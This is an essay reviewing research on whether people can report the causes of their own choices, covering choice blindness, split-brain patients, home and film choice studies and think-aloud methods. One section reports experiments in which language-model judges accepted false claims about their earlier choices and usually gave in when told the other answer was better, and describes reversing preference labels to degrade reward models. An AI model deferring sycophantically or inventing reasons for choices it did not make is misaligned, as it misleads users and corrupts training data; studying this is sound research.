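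On the first objection, the researchers pointed to participants' surprise when they learned of the trick. In the 2005 study, before revealing it, they asked those who had reported nothing whether they would notice such a swap, and 84% said they would. It would be odd to say this after noticing a swap and politely ignoring it. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) had people choose again between faces after a swap, and the false feedback carried over into their later choices, which politeness about one card would not explain.

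The second objection led to a better test. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and handed them a clipboard with 12 moral statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One statement was that the government ought to be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism. When participants turned the page over the back of the clipboard, a slip carrying some of the statements stuck there and exposed new versions underneath. "Forbidden" was now "permitted", next to the person's own unchanged rating. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which now meant the opposite.

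People caught just under half of these reversals, far more than with the faces, but 69% accepted at least one of the two. Many argued coherently for the view they had just rejected. Hall's team had tried to make corrections easy by saying that they had no agenda and would not judge anyone's opinions. Participants could also always claim to have misread the question, as those who noticed a reversal usually did.

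Weak preferences explain part of the result. The more strongly people had agreed or disagreed with a statement, the more likely they were to catch its reversal. But even when they had circled 1 or 9, the ends of the scale, they missed 31% of the reversals. They also judged the firmness of their own views poorly. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general caught no more reversals than the rest.

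In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) replaced participants' whole answer sheets before Sweden's 2010 election. While a participant rated 12 policies that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, the experimenter filled in a second sheet favouring the other side and stuck it over the first. Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% accepted a total score that put them in the opposing camp. Their voting intentions then moved an average of 16 points towards that camp on a 100-point scale, compared with 2 points among people whose sheets were unaltered. *Depolarizing American voters* describes a similar experiment in the United States, where false feedback made voters see themselves as more open to competing candidates. The paper suggests that people treat their survey answers as behaviour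 and infer the reasons behind them.

The shift in voting intentions did not recur in Argentina. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) did find that people there were less confident about altered answers than about their own, even when they did not notice the alteration. The Swedish interviews had missed this effect. The researchers call it unconscious detection, but people may simply be less sure of an opinion they don't hold. Either way, some trace of the original answer survived and affected a confidence rating, although the 2005 raters had found no such difference in how certain people's reasons sounded.

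### Detection after guided interviews

If people retain traces of a choice, the right questions might help them recall it. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment with 30 management and engineering students, each of whom had up to three swaps. For two of these, the experimenter handed the student the card and asked why they had chosen it. For the other, the card stayed face down on the table during an interview of 17 to 45 minutes.

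In these sessions, the interviewer had students return in memory to the moment when they first saw the pictures, hear the question again, and describe where they looked, how they compared the faces, and how they knew they had decided. The interviewer never asked "why" and brought students back to that moment whenever they drifted into generalities. One student described laying one remembered face over the other like a tracing, and another imagined how the woman would react to a hello.

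Students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) after a guided interview and 16 of 48 (33%) without one. (Elsewhere the paper counts 24 and 46 swaps, which makes little difference.) These totals cover every form of detection. When they turned the card over, students noticed only 8 of the 25 swaps (32%) after an interview and 5 of the 48 (10%) without one. The other 12 detections after an interview came in the closing session, when the experimenters explained the trick. The interviewer also knew which cards were false. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that this was also true of the original experiment, and that they checked that the interviewer gave no hints about the faces.

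The improvement is still impressive, because a half-hour wait should have made the faces harder to remember. It suggests that participants in the ordinary condition still had a memory of their choice but did not use it. According to the researchers, these participants looked at the card and the interviewer and commented on what they saw.

Petitmengin and colleagues also conclude that the students' accounts of how they chose were reliable. This doesn't follow so easily, because a student only has to remember which face they chose to detect a swap. A shopper in the stocking survey could remember which pair she took and still be wrong about whether its position affected her choice. Petitmengin and colleagues suggest comparing the accounts with recorded eye movements, which would at least test claims such as "I started with the one on the left".

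### Annotators comparing AI answers

Developers train language models partly on people's choices between pairs of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the swap on such choices. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from a public dataset and wrote a justification for ten of their choices. Each justification page showed only one answer, labeled as the one they had chosen, but on four of the ten pages it was the one they had rejected.

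The annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, which leaves 91% undetected. Of the 50 annotators, 39 never objected. One annotator chose between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, and picked the one about the planet Venus. The next page swapped in the other explanation, which describes Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The annotator praised it for giving specific and accurate information.

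An annotator who disliked the displayed answer, or suspected something but said nothing, counted as not having detected the swap. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people who had never objected during the task described the manipulation, and 40% of all participants showed some awareness of it. The 91% therefore measures how often people stayed silent, and they were fooled less often than that. Wu argues that covert detection makes no difference to a developer, who gets the same data whether an annotator missed the swap or noticed it and kept quiet. That is a fair point about the data, but covert detection matters a good deal for any claim about introspection.

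Wu also had language models, with some manual checking, trace the content of each justification to one of the two answers:

| What the justification fits | Number (of 200) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The swapped answer | 42 | "It provides a clear list of steps" (only the swapped answer had one) |
| The original answer | 69 | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| Either or neither (generic) | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |
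| Annotator objected to the swap | 18 | "This is not the answer I selected" |

Only the 42 justifications in the first row, 21% of the total, are like the remark about dark hair in crediting the choice to something that was not in the chosen answer. This number is slightly uncertain, because a second round of review reclassified 13 justifications that the first had put in this group.

The 69 reasons that fit the original answer are more surprising. Wu takes them as evidence of implicit memory in people who could not say that anything had changed. A more mundane explanation is that these annotators wrote down what they had been thinking when they chose and barely read the new page. In that case their reasons may well be true, and they missed the swap because they did not need to look at the answer again. The generic reasons, such as "Good response", can't be checked because they would suit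 almost any answer.

### Language models as judges

Some developers replace human annotators with language models, so Wu ran a version of the test on fifteen models released in 2024 and 2025. Each model chose between two answers and explained its choice. Wu then told the model, matter-of-factly, that it had made the opposite choice and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in between 4% and 33%. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 rejected the claim in 99 of 100 trials. In the remaining trial, it first called an answer unhelpful and repetitive, then praised the same answer as focused and clear.

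The models' better record is not evidence of introspection, because their first reply was still in the conversation and anyone who read it could have spotted the error. When Wu removed the reasoning from the first reply and left only the choice, acceptance rose significantly in four models. For DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu concludes that some models had been comparing the new message with their earlier text rather than monitoring their own choices.

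But even the choice alone contradicted the message, so these models may have deferred to the user without overlooking anything. They clearly did defer in another condition, where the message reported the model's choice correctly but called the other answer much better and asked the model to reconsider. The median model gave in 91% of the time. A model's new reasons for the other answer may therefore reflect a trained tendency to agree, which is a different failure from the one in the card experiment, though the text may look the same.

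Wu's last experiment used reward models, which learn from human preferences to score answers and then guide a language model's training. Wu reversed randomly chosen preferences in the training data. Reversing 10% lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, too little for most quality checks to catch. But the average gap between its scores for better and worse answers halved once about 16% of preferences were reversed. For a larger reward model, this took 33%. With half the preferences reversed, choosing the answer the reward model scored highest from up to 64 was no better than choosing at random.

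These results show how much damage unnoticed errors could do, but not how common they are, because Wu set the error rates. The human experiment can't be used to estimate real rates, because its swaps came after people had chosen, and no real platform swaps the answers. To find out how stable the preferences are, researchers would have to ask the same annotators to judge the same pairs again, which Wu lists as future work.

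### Reasons in ordinary training data

For the same reason, the 91% figure does not measure how often annotators' ordinary explanations are wrong. Someone who explains a choice they did make, with the answer they chose in front of them, has no false evidence to mislead them. Wu's page also hid the alternative, while professional platforms often keep both answers on screen.

The experiments are more informative about whether a reviewer could pick out the ungrounded reasons. Wu found that the justifications for undetected swaps were indistinguishable from ordinary ones in length and in the time people took to write them. The 2006 interviews found the same for hesitation, hedging and vocabulary. Suppose that a share s of the reasons in a dataset are ungrounded, and that some feature, such as running to more than 20 words, occurs in a fraction u of the ungrounded reasons and a fraction g of the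 grounded ones. Among the reasons with that feature, the ungrounded share is

s·u / (s·u + (1 − s)·g).

If u and g are equal, this reduces to s. For example, if 30% of the reasons in a developer's data are ungrounded, the developer could discard every short reason and still have 30% ungrounded among the rest. The swap experiments are evidence that u and g are close for fluency, length and timing, but they leave s unknown.

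Even that evidence is indirect, because the researchers compared reasons for swapped and real choices, and either group may contain both grounded and ungrounded reasons. Of Wu's 182 undetected cases, only 42 clearly drew on the wrong answer. If the reasons given in those 42 cases were on average eight words longer than the rest, the group's average would rise by less than two words, which a study of this size could easily miss. The interviews about faces used many more measures, but they also mixed reasons tied to the wrong face with vague ones that might have been true. A stricter test would compare only the reasons that fit the wrong item with reasons people demonstrably had before they chose.

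The researchers could identify the false reasons in these experiments by their content only because they knew that the person had chosen something else. Ordinary annotation has no such known mismatch between the choice and the reasons given for it. If the annotator had really chosen the answer about the brightest object in the sky, the same praise would have entered the dataset as a normal rationale.

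## Split-brain patients' explanations of their own actions

Participants in the choice-blindness experiments still had some memory of the face they had chosen, and the right interview could help them recall it. But for some people who have had surgery for epilepsy, researchers can design a test in which the part of the brain that produces speech never receives the information behind the patient's choice.

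### The operation

The corpus callosum is the largest bundle of nerve fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. Since the 1940s, surgeons have sometimes cut it to stop seizures from spreading in people whose epilepsy does not respond to other treatment. These split-brain patients generally behave normally and say they feel unchanged. The effects of the surgery show up in tests that send information to only one half of the brain.

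Such tests are possible because each half of the brain receives signals about only one side of what a person sees. Each eye sends signals to both halves, but everything to the left of the point the person is looking at goes to the right half, and everything to the right goes to the left half. In an intact brain, the two halves then share this information through the corpus callosum. To send a word to only one half, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, had their patient stare at a dot and flashed the word to one side of it for 100 to 150 milliseconds, too briefly for the eyes to move to it.

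Each half also controls the fingers of the opposite hand, while speech usually comes from the left half alone. Doctors can check which half controls speech before surgery by briefly putting one half to sleep with an injected drug and seeing whether the patient can still talk. A split-brain patient who sees a picture on the left will therefore often say they saw nothing, then point to a matching object with the left hand. Similarly, patients typically can't name an object held in the left hand, but Michael Miller of UC Santa Barbara describes patients who run a comb through their hair when told to use whatever is in that hand.

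### The claw and the shovel

The best-known explanation by a split-brain patient came from P.S., a right-handed boy who had the operation in January 1976. Michael Gazzaniga, who tested him with Joseph LeDoux, describes the experiment in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998). They showed a chicken's claw to P.S.'s left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right hemisphere, and had him choose matching pictures from a set in front of him. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel.

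When researchers asked P.S. why he had chosen the chicken and the shovel, he said it was simple: the claw went with the chicken, and you needed a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. *Scientific American* attributes this answer to his left hemisphere, the only one that could speak. As *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* points out, one would have expected him to explain the chicken but not the shovel.

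By the time he answered, P.S. could look at the cards and at both his hands. His left hemisphere therefore had information about the claw, the chicken, the shovel and where each hand was pointing. It also had his knowledge of farms and, presumably, of his brain operation and the pictures being flashed on both sides of the screen. It had no information about the snow scene. He could have worked out that something on the left of the screen had prompted him to choose the shovel, and he might even have guessed that it was snow, but he could not have known, so "I don't know" would have been an accurate answer.

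The first half of his reply was probably true, since his left hemisphere did see the claw. He gave the true reason and the false one in a single sentence, with equal confidence. The second half was wrong as an answer to the experimenters' question, which was why he pointed to the shovel, though it could be read as a justification, because a shovel does have a use in a chicken shed.

### Commands to the right half

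In another kind of test, the experimenters flashed a command to the right half of the brain. In Gazzaniga's accounts, a patient shown the word "walk" stood up and started to leave. Asked where he was going, he said he wanted to get a Coke. When the command was "laugh", P.S. laughed, and then explained that the experimenters had a funny way of making a living.

The speaking half of the brain had more information here than in the picture test, because a patient can feel himself walking or hear himself laughing. It lacked only the word on the screen. Wanting a Coke did not make the patient get out of his chair, but if he then went and fetched one, his answer accurately described what he intended by the time he gave it.

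These tests require a right half that can read, and P.S.'s could also answer questions. LeDoux and colleagues asked him questions aloud with the key words missing, flashed those words to his right half, and had him answer with Scrabble letters. He spelled "Paul" in answer to "Who are you?" When asked what job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race", though he said aloud that he wanted to be a draftsman. He could not name the flashed words on any of these trials, which is direct evidence that the information had not reached the half that speaks.

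### The interpreter

Gazzaniga and LeDoux proposed that the left half of the brain contains an "interpreter", a mechanism that explains behaviour after the fact by fitting a story to whatever information is available. In *Scientific American*, Gazzaniga extended the idea to a general search for order, even where there is none.

In one guessing game, a light appears at the top of a screen 80% of the time and at the bottom 20%, in random order. People look for a pattern and are right only 68% of the time, the score expected from guessing "top" on a random 80% of trials (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Always guessing "top" would score 80%. Gazzaniga reports that the right half of the brain does this, while patients asked to explain the left half's guesses always produce a theory. The game is good evidence that people tend to look for patterns, but it doesn't test whether they know what caused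 their own actions.

Gazzaniga also applies the interpreter to people with intact brains. The shovel example can't establish this separate claim, because an intact corpus callosum would have carried the snow scene to the speaking hemisphere. The claim needs evidence that causes can fail to reach speech in intact brains too, and Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers are better evidence of that. The P.S. case adds an instance where the cause certainly did not reach speech, and he neither noticed the gap nor sounded any less sure.

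The case of a patient called TJ is closer to the ordinary one. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) had her copy patterns with coloured blocks. Her right hand could not even arrange four blocks into a square, and she said there was something wrong with her vision. Her left hand then did the task easily. Bekir and colleagues suggest that the interpreter may have produced her explanation, but call the observation anecdotal. However, the left half of the brain controls the right hand, so TJ was explaining a failure of the same half that was speaking. She misjudged what that half could do, and people with intact brains can make the same kind of mistake.

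### How far to trust the evidence

Gazzaniga has said that his first three cases were unusual, because most people's right hemispheres can't handle even rudimentary language. P.S. was more unusual still. *Scientific American* paraphrases P.S.'s answer about the shovel but doesn't count how often patients admitted that they didn't know. Some patients offered no story at all. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient called Joe, who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, and whose comments showed no insight into why. The famous answers therefore show that patients can confabulate, but not how often.

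Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) posed a bigger challenge in *Split brain*. They tested two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. Both could identify and locate objects anywhere in view well above chance, whether they answered in words or with either hand, but they could not compare two objects on opposite sides. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation splits perception without creating two conscious perceivers. If P.S. had been like these patients, he might simply have said that he saw snow.

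Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) replied in *Unifying control over the body* that the same results could arise in other ways. Deeper connections that the surgeon leaves intact may carry rough information about location, and each half of the brain may have some control over the hand on its own side. The two halves can also exchange cues through tiny movements of the eyes or face, which patients have years to learn. One earlier patient, LB, could name digits from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but took longer for larger ones. He said he counted silently until a number "stood out".

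The two groups disagree about what the 2017 data show. Volz and colleagues say that information about location crossed between the hemispheres but information about identity did not, whereas Pinto and colleagues report above-chance recognition of identity too. They also disagree about response times, which were similar for the two sides when patients answered with their hands. Volz and colleagues reply that practised cueing could be fast, and that the 2017 paper gave no times for most of the spoken answers, where a delay would be most informative.

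In a 2020 joint review, de Haan and colleagues, who came from both camps, agreed that split-brain patients can detect and locate things across the whole visual field, even when answering in words. Earlier patients who said they saw "nothing" may have meant that they couldn't identify or name what they saw. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say whether these patients have one consciousness or two.

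Bekir and colleagues have since tested a new group of patients in Germany. Surgeons had cut the corpus callosum completely in three of them, but had left about a centimetre at the back in a fourth, BT. In two of the tasks, patients had to answer in words, saying how many fingers the experimenter was holding up on one side and naming objects by touch.

| Patient | Corpus callosum | Fingers on right / left | Objects in right / left hand |
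|---|---|---|---|
| BT | about 1 cm left | 4 of 4 / 4 of 4 | 5 of 5 / 4 of 5 |
| NR | fully cut | 4 of 5 / 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 / 3 of 5 |
| TJ | fully cut | 3 of 3 / 0 of 3 | 6 of 6 / 0 of 1 |
| LJ | fully cut | no data | 4 of 5 / 1 of 5 |

The numbers are very small. NR named three of the five objects placed in his left hand. Bekir and colleagues treat this as chance performance, because someone with a one-in-five chance of naming each object would get at least three right 5.8% of the time. One more correct answer would have reversed that conclusion. Unless NR knew which five objects to expect, guessing would also do that well far less often, so some information was probably getting through. A touch test on TJ is more convincing. She located touches on the same hand 26 times out of 26, but only 4 times out of 30 when she had to show the matching spot on the other hand.

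BT's results are the more surprising because, according to textbook anatomy, his remaining fibres should carry little besides vision. In a brain-imaging study of the same group, *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found that activity in the two halves of the brain was still widely coordinated after partial cuts, but that complete cuts severely disrupted this coordination. All four patients in the table kept their deeper connections, so these alone can't explain why only BT did well. He took the tests about six years after surgery, and his brain may have reorganised by then.

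The dispute continues. In the abstracts for *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*, a Cognitive Neuroscience Society symposium held in March 2026, Miller reports that some of the German patients repeated the 2017 task with eye-tracking and showed no sign of unified control. De Haan defended the 2017 conclusion in the same session. Differences between patients may explain part of the disagreement.

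To judge a patient's explanation, we need to know whether information about the action's cause was available for speech on that occasion, not how many conscious minds the patient has. P.S.'s failure to name the flashed words is good evidence that it often was not, at least in the first year or so after his surgery.

### A path from the decision to the report

Let C be the true cause of an action, and S everything that reaches the part of the system that reports on it. If there is no other path, the report can depend on C only through S. The best the reporter can do is to name the most likely cause given S, so the chance of being right is at most

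max P(c | S),

where c ranges over the possible causes. Anyone else who had S could do equally well.

Suppose that when a patient's left hand picks a shovel, the right half of the brain has seen snow 60% of the time, a garden 30% of the time and a building site 10% of the time. A patient who always says "I must have seen snow" will be right 60% of the time, and so will a stranger who can see the cards. This policy is much better than P.S.'s, but it involves no more access to the cause. Without a path from the cause to the report, a correct report can only be a lucky guess or a well-informed inference.

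S can grow, however. In one experiment that de Haan and colleagues describe, the experimenters flashed a digit on Joe's left and had him guess it aloud, while his left hand pointed up or down to mean "higher" or "lower". He reached the right number this way. If the digit had not already reached his left half, the path ran through the open air, and anyone watching his hand could have followed it too. (De Haan and colleagues note that he may instead have known the digit and had trouble saying it.)

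An experimenter can test for a path directly by changing the cause and keeping everything else the same. For example, the experimenter could show the right half of the brain a garden instead of snow. If the left hand still picks the shovel, the patient should now mention the garden if the path works, and otherwise has no reason to change the explanation.

Unlike P.S., a language model has some access to the internal states from when it produced the answer it is explaining. Most language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. When a transformer writes an explanation after its answer, each layer can use what the layers below it computed at earlier points in the text, including the point where the model produced the answer. This access is partial because what the top layer computed at those points affects later words only through the word the model wrote.

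BT's centimetre of fibre suggests that even a partial path can carry a lot of information. But a path only makes an accurate report possible, and imitation training does not require a model to use it. Experiments are needed to tell whether a particular model does, and some have found that a model can predict its own behaviour better than other models can predict it.

The comparison with P.S. is much closer when one system decides and another explains. Suppose a bank uses one model to approve or reject loans, then gives the application and decision to a second model, which writes to the customer explaining the reasons. If the first model rejected someone because of their postcode, the second may write a fluent letter citing their low income instead. Training the second model on letters by experienced loan officers would improve its prose but would not fix this problem. Its letters could become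 more accurate if it were trained on records of what the first model decided when the bank changed one detail of an application and ran the model again, but they would still be inferences about another system.

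## Accurate reports of how people chose homes and films

A bank can measure how much one detail of a loan application matters by changing it and rerunning its loan model. Psychologists can do something similar with a person by having them choose repeatedly between options whose features vary. They can then compare how much each feature influenced the choices with what the person says mattered. In the largest study of this kind, people knew much more about their own choices than the 1977 experiments suggested.

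### Estimating what mattered

An attribute weight is a number that represents how much one feature of an option counts in a person's choices. If a renter cares about size, kitchen and quiet, a researcher scores each feature from 0 (the worst on offer) to 1 (the best). A home of 2,000 square feet scores 0.5 for size if the homes range from 1,000 to 3,000.

| | Size | Kitchen | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
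| Home A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Home B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The standard model multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. For a renter with weights of 0.75 on size, 0.20 on kitchen and 0.10 on quiet, home A is worth 0.60 + 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.69 and home B is worth 0.54. Another renter, with weights of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, values A at 0.41 and B at 0.72.

The researcher has to work backwards, from choices to weights. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model turns the difference in value into a probability:

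P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(V_A − V_B))),

where V is the value of a home and k measures how reliably the person picks the one they value more. If k is 10, the first renter picks A 82% of the time and the second only 4%. So if an unknown renter picks A, that choice is about 19 times as likely under the first set of weights as under the second. A single choice rules out little, because many other weights also favour A. But the probabilities multiply from one choice to the next, and after 100 varied pairs only a narrow range of weights still fits well. (The same procedure works on language models, which don't get tired.)

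But not everyone weighs and adds. A renter who looks only at size will pick A, while one who counts how many features are better in each home will pick B, which has the better kitchen and is quieter.

In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks based on 11 factors, and inferred from the ratings how each of them used the factors. In some studies of this kind, researchers also asked the judges how much weight they gave each factor, and compared their answers with the inferred weights. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, describe the results of these comparisons as mixed. They argue that studies from the 1970s and 1980s probably misjudged people's insight by assuming that everyone decides by weighing each factor and adding up the results.

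A renter might want a large home on a quiet street and reject everything else. Size then decides the choice on quiet streets but has no effect on busy ones. If a researcher shows this renter equal numbers of large and small homes on quiet and busy streets, and fits a model that can only add the effects of size and quiet, the model will give each a weight of 0.5. The renter's description is exactly right, but it doesn't match the fitted weights, so the researcher may conclude that the renter has poor insight.

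Both of Slovic's stockbrokers combined factors in this way to a substantial degree. *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* reports a result that also fits the argument. When people described their own rules as essentially additive, predictions based on those descriptions closely matched those of a fitted additive model.

### A hundred choices and nine attributes

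Morris and colleagues recruited 300 Americans online for each of five studies and analysed data from 1,144 of them. They excluded the rest for reasons such as failing comprehension questions or admitting they had paid little attention.

In three of the studies, participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films. A table listed nine attributes of each option, and participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice. The homes were imaginary and differed in attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The films were real and had user ratings for attributes such as plot, dialogue and cinematography. Participants later had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. The researchers told everyone at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not say that they would have to report it.

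Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute, ticked the ones they had cared about at all, and picked the one they had used most. They also read about three shortcuts and said how well each described what they had done. The shortcuts were deciding on one attribute alone, giving equal weight to every attribute considered, and noting which option was better on an attribute but not by how much. People could use none of these, one of them, or some in combination, which makes six possible methods. The researchers estimated which method best fitted each person's choices, and found that only 40% of people had used full weighing and adding, which involves none of the shortcuts.

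For each participant, they then correlated the nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones.

| Choices | Average correlation | Without people who used one attribute | Named the whole method correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | .80 | .75 | 35% |
| Homes, different pairs for each person | .86 | .82 | 36% |
| Films | .57 | .52 | 47% |

About half the participants in the home studies had used a single attribute, and they could score a perfect 1 just by naming it. The others did nearly as well (middle column). Participants also did more than identify the attributes they had ignored. When the researchers looked only at each person's three most heavily weighted attributes, the average correlations were .71 and .80 for homes, though only .42 for films.

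People knew less about their method than about their weights. Only 35% named the right method, though that is well above the 17% or so expected from random guessing. Errors in fitting can't explain many of the wrong answers, since the same analysis identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of simulated choosers. A renter, for example, may know that size mattered most without knowing whether an extra 1,000 square feet counted for more than an extra 100.

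Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results of the home studies. The scientists' average forecast for the correlation was .44. Only three guessed .80, and none guessed higher. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at .32. The scientists were too pessimistic only about the weights, as their average forecast for naming the method, 36%, was almost exactly right.

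### Paid observers

A renter could give an accurate report without introspection, just by noticing that they kept picking the larger home. The other two studies therefore used the observer test. Their version was stricter than the one from 1977, in which observers had only a general description of the situation. Each observer watched all 100 choices of one earlier participant, then answered the same questions about that person. Observers, unlike the original participants, earned a bonus for accuracy.

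The observers' correlations averaged about .63 for homes and .32 for films, compared with .80 and .57 for the people who made the choices. The choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely to name the whole method correctly, although the statistical evidence for that difference was much weaker.

This is good evidence that the choosers knew something the observers didn't, but that conclusion depends on who the observers were. The fitting program is also an outside observer, since it uses only the choices, and in simulations its weights matched the true ones almost perfectly. The choices therefore contained the information, and the participants were better at extracting it than other people, but not better than every possible observer.

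Their advantage may also have come from something other than introspection, such as having known for years that they would hate a small home. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in age, race and other demographics. These checks are indirect, since two people of the same age and background can want very different homes. Some participants may also have decided early on to go by size and simply remembered that decision. Their reports would then be right for the same reason as those of Beauvois and Cambon's memorisers, who explained their ratings with the theory they had used to make them.

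### How far the accuracy extends

Most real choices are not presented in a table. The researchers named all nine attributes, so participants only had to rate them, whereas someone writing a rationale also has to think of the reasons. Participants also described their choices in their own words, but Morris and colleagues did not analyse those answers in the paper. They warn that people choosing in social situations may not want to know, or to admit, what influenced them.

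The models allow for shortcuts, but they assume that the effect of one attribute never depends on another, so they would misrepresent a renter who values a large home only if it is on a quiet street. Additional analyses suggested that such interactions were not a serious problem here. Any errors in the models add noise, so the researchers regard their accuracy figures as lower bounds.

If half the variation in a person's fitted weights is noise, reports that correlate .90 with their true weights will correlate only about .64 with the fitted ones (.90 × √0.5). This is a reason for caution about a less favourable result from Farber (2026), a student thesis that found limited awareness among 471 people choosing foods with nine attributes. Each person made only 27 choices, while Morris and colleagues' simulations had indicated that accurate estimates needed closer to 100.

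*Parental rights or parental wrongs* also reaches a pessimistic conclusion, about parents choosing among schools with seven attributes. Parents' importance ratings had an average correlation of only .40 with the weights fitted to their choices. But this correlation compares parents with one another on each attribute, so it also depends on how generously each parent uses the rating scale. In a more direct comparison, the match was fairly good, with stated and fitted weights pointing to different schools in only 18% of 2,674 choices.

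People's accuracy in the home and film studies ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. Some of this spread must be noise, because each person's score rests on only nine pairs of numbers. Differences in choice method, model fit and understanding of the questions explained about a quarter of the spread at most. None of the other measures tried, including questionnaires about self-reflection and insight and tests of attention and reasoning, reliably predicted accuracy. A developer therefore could not use people's own ratings of their insight to select those who give accurate explanations.

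### Why the stocking shoppers did worse

The causes in the home studies were all things that participants had to read about and would readily accept as reasons, unlike a stocking's position in a row. Morris and colleagues could not have found a position effect, because they shuffled the order of the attributes and of the two homes, and their models had no weight for left or right. They also excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time. This sensibly removes careless participants, but it would also remove anyone with an extreme form of the bias in the stocking survey.

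However, people can misreport the effect of a cause even when they have read about it and can name it. Readers of the job file knew that the applicant had spilled her coffee, but still misreported how this affected their liking for her. Renters may report more accurately because they use the features they compare, such as two kitchens, to decide, whereas the spill changed the readers' impression without their treating it as a reason to like her. Likewise, the students who said "Tide" remembered the words "ocean–moon" but had not treated them as a reason to name a detergent. People seem to report well on the features they weigh, but badly on influences that change their response without being weighed.

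Even so, the home studies count against the broadest version of Nisbett and Wilson's claim. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to make mistakes when the real cause appeared among many plausible factors that had no effect. Renters who decided on one attribute saw it listed with eight such factors, and most of them still named the right one. A causal theory that everyone shares can't explain that, because it would give every renter the same answer. Like the families who ranked colleges, the renters may have been reporting only which features they liked. But that is much of what people want to learn when they ask why someone chose a home.

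Morris and colleagues suggest an experiment combining the two kinds of cause, since subtle visual cues can alter how much weight people give to an attribute. If people could accurately report that change in themselves, a shared theory or long familiarity with their own tastes probably wouldn't explain their accuracy.

### Attention to one's own thinking

Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, proposes that people fail to report some causes only because they were not attending to them. The title refers to a famous experiment in which people absorbed in a visual task failed to notice a clearly visible gorilla walking through the scene. People may miss some steps in their own thinking in the same way. For example, someone who estimates how common homicide is may go by how easily examples come to mind, and could perhaps learn to notice this. Morris doesn't expect anyone to observe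 how memory finds the examples.

If this is right, the limits of introspection depend partly on skill, and the wide differences between renters may reflect how closely they attended to their own choices. The home studies can't test this, because everyone received the same instruction to pay attention. In MacCoun's earlier experiment, such an instruction made no significant difference. Morris thinks instructions alone will usually fail, because the mental steps may last only hundredths of a second, people must also attend to the task, and they easily slip from observing into theorising. People may need long practice, through meditation or guided interviews like those of Petitmengin and colleagues. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a failed experiment could always be explained by too little training.

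Morris acknowledges that direct evidence is scarce. Therapists and meditation teachers often say that their methods reveal hidden mental processes, but they almost never check this against objective measures. In one experiment, feedback made people better at judging how likely their answers in a visual task were to be right, and the improvement carried over to a memory task. But participants may have become better at inferring their accuracy, rather than at observing how they reached their answers.

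Morris suggests separating the two by using the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like things they have seen repeatedly. They usually deny that familiarity influenced them and cite something irrelevant instead. A researcher could train people in a general technique such as meditation, which teaches them nothing about this effect, and see whether more of them then report the influence of familiarity. The effect disappears, however, when people see all the repetitions of an item in a row. Someone who can observe the process should then report no influence, while someone who has merely adopted the theory that familiar things are likeable would probably still claim one.

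## Thinking aloud during a task

Morris's proposals require people to learn to watch their own thinking. An older method requires only that they say whatever comes to mind while they work on a problem. A researcher then uses the recording to infer how they solved it. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) sets out a theory of when such recordings can be trusted, partly in reply to Nisbett and Wilson.

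### What people can say as they work

In Ericsson and Simon's model, whatever a person is attending to sits briefly in short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items at a time. People can say these items aloud. They can't report a step that never entered short-term memory, so they have to infer an answer if asked about it.

Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head has to keep several intermediate results in mind, such as 315 (7 × 45), and can report them. When adding 3 and 4, the same person usually recalls the answer in one step and has nothing to report except 7. With enough practice, a task like the multiplication can become more like the addition, with fewer intermediate results to report.

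Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalisation. At Level 1, people voice thoughts that are already in words. At Level 2, they put nonverbal thoughts, such as a mental image of a puzzle piece, into words. At Level 3, they process their thoughts further before speaking, for instance by picking out only thoughts of a certain kind or working out why they did something. The theory predicts that Level 1 has no effect on how people do the task and that Level 2 may slow them down. Level 3 can change their thinking, because it makes them attend to things they would otherwise ignore.

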